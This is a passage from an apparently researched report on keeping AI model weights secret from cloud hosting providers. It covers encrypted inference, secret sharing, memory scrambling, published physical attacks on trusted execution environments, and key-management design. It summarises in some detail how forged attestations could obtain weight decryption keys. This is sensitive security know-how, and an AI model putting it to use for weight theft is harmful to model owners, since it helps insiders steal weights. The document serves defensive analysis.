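Multiplying two encrypted blocks takes much more work. In CKKS, each block has two parts but the product has three, so the computer has to run another compute-intensive step to get back to two. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) describes the overhead as substantially higher than for other operations. Encrypting the weights would also increase their size. At 750 bytes per weight, the one-terabyte model from earlier would grow to 750 terabytes and fill 6,000 accelerators instead of eight. This is an upper estimate, because the owner could use smaller blocks wherever fewer multiplications remain before the next bootstrapping.

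*Encryption-Friendly LLM Architecture* (2024) describes a design in which the server adapts a model to a customer's private data by training a small set of additional weights. These stay encrypted, but the original model's weights, which are the expensive ones to train, stay readable. None of the systems timed above encrypts all of a model's weights, so 33 seconds per token is better treated as a minimum for doing so than as an estimate.

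### Splitting the weights between companies

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) hides a number by splitting it into shares held by different parties. Suppose the owner splits the weight 2 into 7 and −5, and the weight 1 into 9 and −8. The owner gives 7 and 9 to Amazon, and −5 and −8 to Google. For the inputs 4 and 5, Amazon computes 7 × 4 + 9 × 5 = 73 and Google computes −5 × 4 − 8 × 5 = −60. The two results add up to 13, which is 2 × 4 + 1 × 5. Real systems choose the shares at random from a fixed range and wrap around at the end, like a clock, so one share alone reveals nothing about the weight.

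The companies must not add their results together after each layer, because anyone who sees enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can work out its weights. So the 13 stays split, and in the next layer both the weights and the inputs are split into shares. Neither company can then do its part of a multiplication alone, because some products combine Amazon's share of a weight with Google's share of an input.

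The standard solution uses random numbers prepared in advance. To multiply 2 by 4, the companies might use 9, 5 and their product, 45, with all three also split into shares. They reveal two differences, 2 − 9 = −7 and 4 − 5 = −1, which don't expose the 2 or the 4 to someone who doesn't know the 9 and the 5. The answer is then 45 + (−7 × 5) + (−1 × 9) + (−7 × −1) = 8, and each company can compute its own share of that sum. They need fresh random numbers for the next run.

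This requires the companies to exchange messages throughout the calculation. Ma, Li and Schmid (2026) explain in *FuseFSS* that GPUs have made the large multiplications fast, and that most of the remaining overhead comes from functions such as softmax and from rescaling numbers. These steps involve comparisons, and a company that holds only a share of a number can't tell whether the number is above or below a threshold. Their software ran 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as the best earlier GPU system of its type and sent 9% to 16% less data. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) reports under 10 milliseconds per prediction for a much smaller, non-language model, and finds that once the computation is this fast, the remaining overhead comes from the network. If the parties are two cloud companies, that network runs between their data centres, which would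 make the delays worse.

MPC is also slow for models of the size in the table. *FESC* (2026), a paper on private inference with long inputs, cites an older system, PUMA, that takes five minutes to produce one token with LLaMA-7B.

Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, but their method also works when the weights are split into two sets of shares held by different providers. A technician, administrator or executive at one provider would then find only random-looking numbers. The protection fails if the providers cooperate or if someone gains access to both. A government with power over both could demand the two sets and add them together to recover the weights. The owner could hold one set itself, but it would then need machines to do its half of the computation, and it rents because it doesn't have enough.

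### Talaria

*Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, March 2026) describes Talaria, a system that avoids most of this overhead by leaving the weights readable. Talaria is designed to hide prompts and answers from a cloud provider that runs its own model. The user's data stays in a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the provider is not supposed to be able to read, while the provider's ordinary GPUs do the multiplications that involve the weights.

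Before sending data to the GPUs, the virtual machine adds a random mask. If it adds 10 and 20 to the inputs 4 and 5, the GPUs receive 14 and 25 and, using the weights from the earlier example, return 53 and 75. The virtual machine then subtracts 40 and 60, the outputs the mask alone would have produced, to get the correct outputs, 13 and 15. It can work out the 40 and 60 with little computation because the GPUs multiplied a set of basic masks by the weights during setup, and every later mask is a secret mixture of those basic masks. In tests, an attacker trying to reconstruct prompts got 1.34% of the tokens right on average, down from over 97.5% without protection. The protection did not change the model's output.

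Huang and colleagues assume that the provider is "honest-but-curious", meaning that it follows the agreed procedure but studies everything it can see. They reason that it would not risk its customers' trust by tampering. They also exclude physical attacks. Even an honest-but-curious provider is a threat to the developer's weights, since it can copy readable weights from its own GPUs while following the procedure. *SpliTEE* (2026) divides the work in a similar way and also protects the weights only from the user.

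This masking method is hard to apply to the weights. The owner could add random numbers to the weights and later subtract their effect from the output, but that effect depends on the input, so the owner would have to recalculate it for every token. With fully random masks, this takes as much computation as running the layer. Simpler masks would take less computation to remove but would hide less.

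### Keeping some layers on the owner's machines

The owner could instead withhold part of the model. Suppose a model has 100 layers of equal size, and the owner runs the first five and the last five itself. The provider runs the ninety in between and never receives the other weights. For each token, the owner and the provider send each other a list of perhaps 16,000 numbers, which at two bytes per number is only about 32 kilobytes each way. But the next token can't start until the current one is finished, so every token has to wait for a round trip. If that takes 20 milliseconds, a 1,000-token answer takes 20 seconds longer. Scattering the owner's ten layers through the model could require ten round trips per token, raising the delay to 200 seconds.

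The owner also has to supply and secure a tenth of the computing power. A thief at the provider would get only 90% of the weights, but those may still be worth stealing. Training replacements for the ten missing layers should cost far less than training a whole model, and the provider can record everything that enters and leaves its own part. If it also resells the model, it may see the users' prompts and the finished answers. Combined with its records, these would give it training examples for the missing layers at both ends.

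### Scrambling the weights in memory

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, June 2026) leaves the weights readable but scrambles their arrangement in the accelerator's memory. Common serving software stores weights in long continuous blocks, so someone who copies the raw memory can tell where one layer ends and the next begins. CloakLM loads the layers in random order, scatters them across memory in two-megabyte pages, and can reshuffle the pages while the model is running. The GPU's address tables record where each page is, so the model works normally. CloakLM also fills spare capacity on the link between the host and the accelerator with dummy traffic, to slow down anyone copying data over it.

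The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. With the usual memory layout, they could reassemble 11 gigabytes of a Llama model from a copy of GPU memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they couldn't reassemble even 64 megabytes in that time. The dummy traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. They measured no slowdown in the model's responses, but loading took 9 seconds longer for the smallest model and 35 seconds longer for the largest. Their evidence about an attacker who taps the link is weaker, because they simulated the tap in software and used a small classifier instead of a language model.

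CloakLM assumes that the host is trustworthy, including its operating system, its drivers and the hypervisor (the software that runs the virtual machines). It is meant to stop attackers who get raw data from outside the host, for example with a probe on the link or from a neighbouring machine. Those attackers could include a lone technician, but not an administrator who controls the hypervisor. Anyone who can read the address tables can put the pages back in order, and Jain and colleagues accept that this would defeat any defence that relies only on software to rearrange memory. GPUs often keep these tables in the same memory as the weights, so a complete copy of that memory might include the tables needed to reorder them.

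The copy contains all the weights, even without the tables. A two-megabyte page holds about a million weights at two bytes each, still in their original order. The attack in the test tried different arrangements of the pages until the model gave a known correct answer. A thief with months to spare might do better by matching pages with similar statistical patterns. The stated aim is to make reconstruction cost more than training an equivalent model, but frontier models are so expensive to train that an eight-hour test doesn't show this aim has been met.

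### How far the cost would have to fall

Inference on encrypted weights is mathematically possible but not yet practical for frontier models, although encrypted inference is quickly getting faster. On a single H100, Fan et al. took 1,652 seconds to process a 128-token prompt with an earlier method and 366 seconds with their own. You et al. reported 94.5 seconds for the same model, prompt length and type of GPU, though some of their settings differed.

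The 19,000-fold gap for writing tokens would take about 14 years to close if the cost of encrypted inference halved every year relative to ordinary inference, or a little over four years if it fell tenfold every year. An owner willing to pay ten times the normal price could start using encrypted inference sooner. However, these figures are for encrypted prompts, and the gap is larger for encrypted weights.

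The practical alternative is a trusted execution environment, which decrypts the weights inside hardware designed to keep the provider from reading them. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports a throughput loss of only 4% to 8% on H100 GPUs. However, the weights' secrecy then depends on how well the hardware keeps out a provider with physical access to it.

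## What physical access to a server makes possible

A hacker attacking a server over a network can only send it messages and hope its software mishandles one. Someone with physical access can also measure the electrical signals between the server's chips, swap a part, or rewrite the firmware, the low-level software that starts each component. If an attempt crashes the machine, he can restart it and try again, for weeks if necessary, whereas a remote attacker who kept crashing a customer's server would probably attract attention. If the person with physical access works for the company that owns the building, his colleagues run the cameras and entry logs that would record him.

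Habryka claimed that a competent team with this kind of access could extract a model's weights without much difficulty. He is very probably right about standard servers, where the weights are readable in the host's memory and whoever controls the software beneath the virtual machine can usually copy them without opening the case. Jain and colleagues say that most inference still runs on such servers because confidential computing slows responses. It is less obvious what a team could do against a trusted execution environment, in which the processor encrypts its memory and shuts out the administrator. Researchers have repeatedly tested these environments since 2024, and $1,000 worth of equipment has been enough to break the protection.

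### Assumptions that physical access breaks

A processor holds only a little data at a time and keeps the rest in separate memory chips, which it reaches over wires on the circuit board. *YAVIN* (2026), a paper on chips that compute inside memory, notes that trusted execution designs assume the trusted work happens inside the processor. Data on the wires is outside the processor, so someone with a probe can record it. The link between the host and the accelerator is exposed in the same way. Jain and colleagues cite an attack called Hermes, which rebuilt a neural network exactly by listening to the traffic between a host and its GPU. Confidential computing encrypts the data on both sets of wires, so a listener has to find a weakness in the encryption.

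Memory loses its contents over seconds after the power goes off, or more slowly if the chips are very cold, so a thief who restores the power in time can read what is left. This is called a cold-boot attack. Memory encryption mostly defeats it, because the processor loses the key when it loses power. If the weights in an accelerator's HBM are unencrypted, the thief still can't easily move the memory to another machine, because manufacturers seal it into the same package as the accelerator's processor. He would have to read it through the accelerator, which may erase its memory when it restarts.

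Chip makers build test connections into their products so that their engineers can pause a chip and inspect its internal state. The chip's secrets are safe only if the maker closed these connections before selling it, or locked them with a password that never leaks. A company that buys hundreds of thousands of accelerators may receive diagnostic tools and confidential manuals that outside researchers never see.

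Altered firmware could falsify attestation, the hardware's signed statement about which code it is running, so processors are meant to reject firmware without the manufacturer's signature. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes earlier experiments in which researchers disturbed a processor's voltage or clock during the signature check, and the processor accepted malicious firmware. The mathematics of the signature was sound, but the check is reliable only when the circuit performing it is working normally.

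All these defences also depend on the machine being as its manufacturer built it. An attacker could add a listening device in the supply chain, as eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness* points out, and avoid being seen tampering with the server in the data centre. A cloud company has plenty of opportunities to do this because it orders, receives and installs its own hardware. Amazon and Google also design the Trainium and TPU chips that run Claude, so the model owner has no independent manufacturer to rely on for those chips.

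### Encryption that repeats itself

Current server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same encrypted result until the key changes. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) calls this a major root cause of two of the attacks described below.

Suppose a program stores a series of yes-or-no answers at address 500, each overwriting the last. The processor encrypts yes as 7C and no as 19. Someone recording the signals on the memory wires sees 7C, 7C, 19, 7C. He doesn't have the key, but he can tell that the third answer was different, and if he knows that the first was yes, he knows them all. The encryption also depends on the address, so a yes at address 501 would look different, and he would have to work out again which value means yes there.

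The same leak can expose a cryptographic key. Suppose the secret key is 4071, and to sign a message the processor looks up one of ten table entries for each digit and copies it to a fixed place in memory. Someone who has learned what each entry looks like when encrypted can watch the copies and read off 4, 0, 7 and 1 without breaking the encryption.

This technique works much less well on weights. The processor encrypts memory in 16-byte blocks, so a block of one-byte weights holds sixteen of them and has more than 10³⁸ possible values. The host also writes each block only once or a few times while loading the model, which gives an attacker little chance to work out what the encrypted values mean. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the method as a way to read "low entropy data", meaning data with few likely values. Weights may still leak in other ways. A timeline on the blog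 Unmitigated Risk lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights by studying patterns in encrypted memory.

An attacker who can also write to memory may not need to decrypt anything. In a replay attack, he saves the encrypted form of an old value and puts it back at the same address later, and the processor decrypts it normally. For example, if memory holds a record of which software the machine has loaded, he can save that record while the approved software is running, load his own software, and restore the old record. The machine then attests to software that it isn't running.

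Intel's earlier design for personal computers prevented both problems. It changed the encryption with every write, so the same data looked different each time, and it checked whether anyone had altered or replayed the data. *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on BadRAM, says that newer designs loosened these protections to cover larger memories. *Poster* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) says that Intel wanted to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

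Protecting a larger memory takes more space and more levels of checking, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the processor keeps an 8-byte counter and an 8-byte checksum for every 64 bytes of data. These take up a quarter as much space as the data, which is 128 megabytes for the smaller memory and 250 gigabytes for the larger one. The counters also need protection against replay, so the processor keeps further levels of counters above them, ending in a single value inside the chip. If each counter covers eight below it, the smaller memory needs about eight levels and the larger one about twelve. A single read may have to check several levels. Sakurai says that Intel discontinued the stricter design partly because of its effect on performance.

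### The experiments

The experiments involve three protection systems. Intel's SGX protects the memory of a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP each protect a whole virtual machine.

BadRAM, an attack published in late 2024, altered the description of a memory module that the processor reads from a small chip on the module. This made two addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker could reach data guarded at one address by using the other. CyberInsider reports that this allowed replay attacks and defeated SEV-SNP's attestation. AMD then updated its firmware to check the memory's configuration when the server starts.

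In 2025 the same group, led by researchers at the Belgian university KU Leuven, found a way around such checks. Their new attack, Battering RAM, used a device between the processor and the memory. The device worked normally at startup, so checks at that stage couldn't detect it. Later, "with just a flip of a switch", it began redirecting addresses, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). KU Leuven says the hardware remains exposed despite the fixes for BadRAM.

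WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, also used a device between the processor and memory, but only to read the traffic. The researchers slowed the memory traffic enough to record it and extracted an SGX attestation key within 45 minutes, according to SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion*. They say WireTap mostly breaks secrecy, while Battering RAM mostly breaks integrity, the guarantee that nobody has altered the data.

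Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older generation of server memory. TEE.fail, by Chuang and colleagues, extended WireTap to the newer DDR5. Their listening equipment cost under $1,000 using second-hand instruments, while earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as trusted. AMD's latest processors have a feature that hides encrypted memory from a malicious hypervisor, but it doesn't stop someone from reading the wires that connect to the memory. The researchers did this to recover signing keys from standard cryptographic software inside a protected virtual machine.

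The 2026 attack by Shen and Qin doesn't require physical access to the server. AMD gives each processor a secret seed and derives a different attestation key from it for every firmware version. The derivation works in only one direction, so someone who breaks old firmware shouldn't be able to calculate the key for newer firmware. Shen and Qin used a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021 to run their own code on the processor's built-in security chip and extract the seed. With it, they could forge an attestation for any firmware version, including versions in which AMD had fixed the flaw. The attacker needs full control of the host's software and the ability to change its firmware, which some of a provider's administrators may have. Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack on AMD's Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP, so their result doesn't establish that newer processors have the same weakness.

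| Experiment | Processors affected | Equipment cost | What failed | Vendor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Mainly AMD EPYC, with SEV-SNP | $10, according to SecurityWeek | Integrity and attestation | AMD updated its firmware |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel with SGX and AMD with SEV-SNP, using DDR4 | $50, according to SecurityWeek | Secrecy and integrity | Both companies: out of scope |
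| WireTap (2025) | Intel third-generation Xeon, with SGX | Under $1,000 | Secrecy, and attestation through the stolen key | Intel: out of scope |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel fifth-generation Xeon, with SGX and TDX; AMD Zen 5 EPYC, with SEV-SNP | Under $1,000 | Secrecy on both; attestation on Intel | Both companies: out of scope |
| Shen and Qin (2026) | AMD EPYC Milan, with SEV-SNP | Nothing beyond the server | Attestation | AMD acknowledged the first of two flaws and issued a security brief |

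"Out of scope" means the vendor never promised to stop this kind of attack. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025), AMD said it planned no fix for Battering RAM, and it said the same about TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). Intel also kept to its earlier position and, according to Chuang and colleagues, has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption in existing processors with an update. Machines already in data centres will therefore probably remain vulnerable as long as they are in use. As of 2026, Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for a robust fix in new hardware.

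### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than a memory leak

A memory leak gives the thief whatever was in one machine's memory at the time, but a stolen attestation key can give him the whole model. An owner that uses confidential computing keeps the stored weights encrypted, and its key management service releases the decryption key only to a machine that provides a signed attestation that it is running approved software. With a stolen attestation key, the thief can sign an attestation that his own unprotected machine is a genuine protected one. The service finds the signature valid and sends him the decryption key.

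The thief can then decrypt the entire terabyte without going near an accelerator. The owner's records may show only what looks like another server starting up. He can do the same with the owner's next model, until someone discovers the theft and the service stops accepting the key.

Chuang and colleagues tested part of this attack, although not on model weights. They combined a forged attestation from the host processor with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, which let them pass the checks for Nvidia's confidential computing while running GPU workloads with no protection. The applications they attacked used a toolkit called dstack, and a system that ties the two attestations together more tightly might have detected the mismatch. Even so, the test shows that a secure GPU may not be enough if the host can no longer be trusted.

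The thief still needs the encrypted file and a way to contact the key management service. A provider may have both, since it stores the file and its machines request decryption keys as part of normal operation. Unless the owner checks which individual processor is requesting the decryption key, the thief could buy a used server of the right type and extract the attestation key from it at home, unobserved.

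Under Sakurai's proposal, the organisation that runs a machine signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it owns. A key stolen from a processor outside the organisation then fails the certificate check, which adds only about 5 milliseconds. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects have started using lists of approved processors or checking that a machine is in a secure cloud.

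These checks help much less when the provider itself is the threat. Sakurai assumes that attackers can't physically reach the organisation's machines, and makes the organisation responsible for its own security. The checks force a technician to attack a listed machine at work instead of a used one at home, which makes him easier to catch. But the provider's executives control the listed machines, and if the provider also signs the certificates, they can list a machine prepared for an attack.

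### From one processor to a terabyte of weights

All five experiments attacked host processors or their memory, on single machines that the researchers controlled. None of them copied a frontier model or read an accelerator's HBM. HBM is an attractive target because it holds the weights in readable form, but it is much harder to attack physically than server memory. Server memory plugs into a socket, so an attacker can insert a device between the two, whereas each stack of HBM has a thousand or more data connections inside a sealed package.

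Stealing model weights also requires capturing far more data than stealing an attestation key. TEE.fail could observe only one of at least sixteen memory channels, which was enough because the researchers could steer the data they wanted onto it. An attestation key may be only 256 bits long. The one-terabyte model has 8 trillion bits, about 31 billion times as many, and they are spread over eight accelerators, so a thief who misses one accelerator misses an eighth of the model.

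The link between the host and the accelerators is a more practical place to copy weights from an unprotected server. At the speed that Jain and colleagues measured without their defence, a terabyte would take about 16 minutes to copy. A thief who can only observe traffic has to be doing so when the model loads, or cause a restart so that it loads again. Confidential computing encrypts this link, so the thief would again need a key on a protected server.

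The owner of a production cluster also measures its performance and would notice a server that suddenly ran much more slowly, as WireTap's did. A server going offline for repair probably wouldn't attract attention. If 1% of the 220,000 GPUs at the site that Anthropic rents failed each year, technicians would replace about six every day.

TEE.fail required changes to the operating system as well as a device attached to the memory. The researchers had complete control of both the hardware and the operating system, which many insiders lack. A technician or an administrator would have trouble repeating the experiment alone on a customer's server, but together they would have roughly the same control as the researchers. On machines with Milan processors, an administrator using Shen and Qin's attack would not need the technician.

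An operation with the executives' backing would have advantages that no university team had. It could practise on hundreds of identical machines, get help from the chip maker under some pretext, and fail many times without anyone outside the company finding out. Habryka's claim is therefore plausible for this kind of attacker even on protected machines, if the owner's key management service relies on attestation from a processor like those in the experiments. A state that controlled the provider could also use laboratories equipped to open chips. Such a state is the attacker most likely to try reading HBM directly, which no published experiment has done on a working frontier model.

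## What zero trust would require of a hosting provider

Researchers have broken the protection on servers that were supposed to keep their own operators out. A model owner that wants to stop depending on its provider's honesty therefore needs a precise list of requirements. The usual meaning of "zero trust", which many cloud companies advertise, does not cover a dishonest provider.

### Two meanings of zero trust

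Company networks used to check users when they connected, then let them reach most of the systems inside. In 2020 NIST, the US standards agency, set out an alternative in Special Publication 800-207, *Zero Trust Architecture*. Under zero trust, nobody gets access merely because a request comes from inside the network. The system checks who is asking and from which device, and grants only the access the task needs.

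A model owner that distrusts its host needs zero-trust serving, in which the provider cannot read the weights even if it tries.

A provider can meet NIST's definition of zero trust and still fail the stronger one. Suppose an administrator at the provider asks for access to a slow server. He logs in from a company laptop with a hardware key, a manager approves the request, and the system gives him access to only that server for one hour. His access did not depend on his location, but if it is a standard server, he can spend the hour copying the weights from its memory. NIST's approach limits which employees get in and for how long, which helps against outsiders and administrators acting alone. It cannot restrain the provider's executives, because the provider writes the rules and decides who has satisfied them.

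In their June 2025 paper, Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume the attacker already controls the network, the storage and every machine in the system, except what is inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). Each party treats the others as possible attackers, so the model owner has to plan for an attack by the provider.

Even this standard does not make theft impossible. Pattern Labs and Anthropic quote the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group whose goal is that reading a TEE's contents should no longer be an "economically or logically viable attack" for whoever runs the machine. Whether an attack is economically viable depends on what the attacker would gain. Protection that costs $1 million to break may be enough for most companies' records, but not for a model that cost $200 million to train.

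### What the provider has to supply

The provider's hardware has to isolate the weights from everything else on the server, including the operating system and the hypervisor. Software can't do this alone, because someone who controls the operating system can load software that switches the protection off. The hardware also has to disable debugging tools, which let engineers pause a program and look at its memory.

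The owner can put either a single program or a whole virtual machine inside the protected area. Using a whole virtual machine includes any attached accelerator without special handling. But it also includes the machine's operating system and background services, and a flaw in any of them could expose the weights.

The owner also needs proof that the machine is running the right software. As the machine starts, the hardware computes a fingerprint, called a measurement, of each piece of software. Altering even one bit of the software changes its measurement. The hardware signs the measurements to produce the attestation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say the provider must guarantee that the signing key has not leaked and that the hardware measures correctly.

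A guarantee from the provider is a poor basis for a system meant to work without trusting the provider. The owner is safer if an independent chip maker controls the root of trust, because a dishonest provider would then have to break the chip or get the maker's help. If the provider designs the chip and manages the signing keys, its executives could order a false attestation, and the owner could not detect it.

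The accelerators have to be inside the boundary as well. In the cleanest arrangement, the accelerator decrypts the weights with a key that only it can obtain, and the host processor passes along data it can't read, so the host doesn't need a TEE. The alternative is to decrypt the weights in a TEE on the host and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, which gives an attacker two TEEs to attack instead of one.

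Under the second arrangement, an owner that splits a model across eight accelerators has to check at least nine attestations for each copy. It also has to confirm that they all come from the same server, since Chuang and colleagues got past Nvidia's checks with a GPU attestation from a different computer.

If an accelerator has no built-in protection, the owner can still attach it to the host's TEE and have the hardware or hypervisor block anything else from communicating with it. The weights then cross the link unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that this approach is not fully secure.

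Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a post published with the paper, describes a system that Anthropic was building under this limitation. A small program called a loader decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerator. The loader runs on its own virtual machine, and a hypervisor run by the provider isolates that machine from the rest of the inference software. Anthropic wrote that the features needed to share encrypted host memory with an accelerator weren't well established, and that in the meantime it would rely on its compute providers to secure the data centres and the hypervisors. The system it described in June 2025 falls short of zero-trust serving because it would protect the weights from an intruder elsewhere in Anthropic's own software but not from a provider that altered the hypervisor.

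The provider could also limit its staff's access, although Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat such limits as optional. It can leave its management software out of the customer's virtual machines so that its operators can't log in. It would also have to restrict the administration console that operators usually have, which lets them shut down, duplicate or reconfigure a customer's machines, including the security settings.

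If the TEE works as intended, this access does not expose the weights directly, but it gives an attacker more chances to find a flaw. Outsiders have trouble checking whether limits on it exist. An owner can reasonably count such limits as extra protection against technicians and administrators, but not against executives.

### Software that can read the weights but not leak them

A TEE protects the program inside it from the rest of the machine. But that program can read the weights, and the TEE does not stop it from sending them out. The owner therefore has to know that the program uses the weights only to run the model.

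Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a generic program that can load many different models and contains nothing specific to any of them. The program's file is not normally encrypted, so the provider could take it apart and easily find any secret inside. A generic program also needs fewer updates, so there are fewer chances to slip in a change.

The program should also be small. It may depend on the Linux kernel, a language interpreter and libraries such as PyTorch, and a flaw in any of these could let an attacker take over the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise starting from an empty image and adding only what the program needs.

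This is hard to reconcile with how developers work, since they constantly change their inference software to make it faster. Anthropic planned to keep most of that software outside the protected area, where engineers could change it freely without endangering the weights. The loader would accept a program for the accelerator only if it carried a signature from Anthropic's build server, which would show that several engineers had reviewed the code. This would keep the trusted part small but make the signing system a target, since someone at Anthropic who could misuse it might get the loader to accept a program that leaks the weights.

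### How the key reaches the weights

When a server starts, it needs the data key that the owner used to encrypt the model's weights. This key is random and typically 32 bytes long. In the common arrangement, called envelope encryption, the key management system (KMS) encrypts the data key with a second key that never leaves the KMS. The owner can then store the encrypted, or wrapped, data key beside the encrypted weights in the provider's storage.

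With envelope encryption, the key management service (KMS) doesn't have to process a terabyte of weights, but the secrecy of those weights depends on a 32-byte key. A dishonest provider already has the encrypted weights, so it needs only the key, which is far too small for an egress limit to stop.

In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe, the host starts the TEE and copies the encrypted weights into it. A dishonest provider could start a different program, one that saves the weights to disk after decrypting them, or could start the right program in debugging mode and read its memory. The owner can't prevent either, but the attestation should show what the provider has done, so the KMS can withhold the key.

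The program in the TEE then creates a fresh pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but decrypting it requires the private key. The private key stays inside the TEE, while the public key goes into the attestation, which the hardware signs. The signature covers the public key, so replacing that key would make the signature invalid. This prevents the provider from substituting its own public key to get the KMS to encrypt the data key for the provider.

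Replaying an old attestation wouldn't help either, because only a private key that existed inside an earlier TEE could decrypt the reply. The provider would have to forge the signature with a stolen attestation key, like those in the experiments, or try to tamper with the TEE's source of random numbers so that it could predict them and work out the private key.

Next, the attestation has to reach the KMS. The TEE has no network connection of its own, so the host carries its messages. The provider can delay, record or redirect them, but it can't read the data key in the reply, because the KMS encrypts the key for the TEE. The provider can also impersonate the servers that the TEE contacts and send malformed replies. If the program in the TEE mishandles one, the provider may be able to run its own code there, even though the hardware and its attestation are genuine.

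The KMS checks that the signature comes from a genuine root of trust and that the measurements match software the owner has approved. It should also confirm that debugging is off. If these checks pass, it unwraps the data key, encrypts it with the TEE's public key and sends it back. The provider can look for a mistake in the checks. For example, if the KMS didn't verify signatures correctly, it would release the key to a malicious program with a forged attestation.

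Finally, the TEE decrypts the data key and uses it to decrypt the weights, which then go to the accelerators. The provider can still attack the server physically, intercept data on an unprotected link, or use a debugging feature left enabled on the accelerator. It can also send the model requests designed to make the software misread them and expose its memory.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend that the owner log every use of the KMS to decrypt weights. The log is most useful if the owner also knows how many servers it has asked to start, because an extra key release would then stand out. They also suggest keeping the KMS offline for especially dangerous models and connecting it only when a server needs the key.

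That would be awkward for a popular model. If each of the 1,375 copies in the earlier example restarted once a month, the KMS would receive about 46 requests a day, or one every half hour, and would hardly ever be offline. Keeping the KMS offline makes more sense for a restricted model that runs on a few machines.

### Where to keep the key

Keeping the KMS in the provider's own cloud is the most convenient option, but it defeats the purpose for an owner that distrusts the provider, because the provider would control both the encrypted file and the key. The cloud may already have a setting that releases keys only to approved TEEs, but the provider's software enforces that rule, so someone who controls the software can ignore it. Clouds often keep customers' keys in tamper-resistant hardware, but a thief doesn't have to extract the key if he can get the hardware to use it for him. He also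 wouldn't have to defeat the processor's memory encryption or the attestation.

This arrangement is also vulnerable if someone breaks into the owner's systems. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the owner's administrator account at AWS. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage, finds the key that protects them, edits the rule to give himself access, and decrypts the file. The owner should therefore guard permission to edit the rule as carefully as permission to decrypt the weights.

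The owner can instead run the KMS on its own machine. The provider then has to present an attestation that satisfies the owner's software, and the owner can refuse a request or cut the provider off. But the owner has to build a secure KMS, protect its connection over the internet and verify attestations correctly, all of which are difficult.

If the owner rents that machine from another cloud company, it has to trust that company with the key. An employee there could steal the key but wouldn't have the weights, and an employee at the main provider would have only the encrypted weights. As with weights split between two companies, the protection fails if someone gets access to both companies.

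A KMS can also run inside the TEE that serves the model, so that the key never leaves the protected area. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that RAND's two highest security levels in effect require this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage. If the key exists only in encrypted memory, shutting down the machine or losing power would destroy it.

| Location of the KMS | What a dishonest provider would have to do | Main difficulty for the owner |
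|---|---|---|
| Provider's cloud | Bypass a rule that its own software enforces | Easy to set up, but the provider controls the key |
| Owner's own machine | Get a false attestation, or a flawed program, past the owner's checks | Building the KMS and protecting the connection |
| Inside the TEE | Break into the TEE | Keeping the key through a restart |

Against a dishonest provider, running the KMS on the owner's own machine looks like the better choice. Putting it inside the TEE also keeps the key from the owner's employees, but the key then sits in hardware that the provider can physically attack. If the TEE fails, nobody outside can refuse or notice a request for the key. An owner-run KMS at least records each release, although a good enough forged request would look like any other.

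Anthropic has said it is exploring a system in which other parties check the trusted code and run independent key servers. If the owner split the key so that two of these servers had to approve its release, a thief would have to fool both. This would help against a mistake in one server's checks or a corrupt employee running it, but less against a stolen attestation key, since both servers would probably accept the same forged attestation.

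### Who builds the software

A measurement shows the owner which file a machine is running, but not whether that file is safe. Whoever compiles the source code into the file can add something to it. If the provider does the compiling, the owner can review every line of the source code and still not be sure that the provider hasn't added a way to copy the weights.

An owner that cares only about the weights can solve this by building the program itself. But the program also handles users' questions and the model's answers, so the provider and its customers can't be sure the owner hasn't added a way to read them. This matters most when the provider resells the model under its own name, because it has made promises to those customers.

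A reproducible build turns the same source code into exactly the same file, bit for bit, whoever runs it, so each party can check that a program matches its source code. The owner builds the program and publishes the file. The provider builds it separately and compares the two files. If they match, neither party has added anything that isn't in the source code they both reviewed, and the key management service (KMS) can approve that file's measurement.

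Ordinary build tools don't usually produce reproducible builds. Many record the build time in the finished file, for example, so two untampered builds of the same code made a minute apart would have different measurements. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe up to three stages: compiling the program, putting it in a container with the libraries it needs, and packaging the container as a TEE image. Each stage has to be reproducible, because a difference at any of them changes the final measurement.

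Where a reproducible build isn't practical, they suggest using analysis tools to compare the finished file with the source code, or running a program that a third party has built and vouched for. Both options are weaker, because an analyst can miss a well-hidden change and a third party is one more organisation to trust.

Matching builds don't rule out sabotage of the tools. If the owner and the provider download the same corrupted compiler, they will produce the same corrupted file, and the comparison will succeed. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk showing that the tools for building Intel SGX programs were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker on the network could have replaced them. The owner and the provider would be safer getting their tools from different places.

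### Old versions with known flaws

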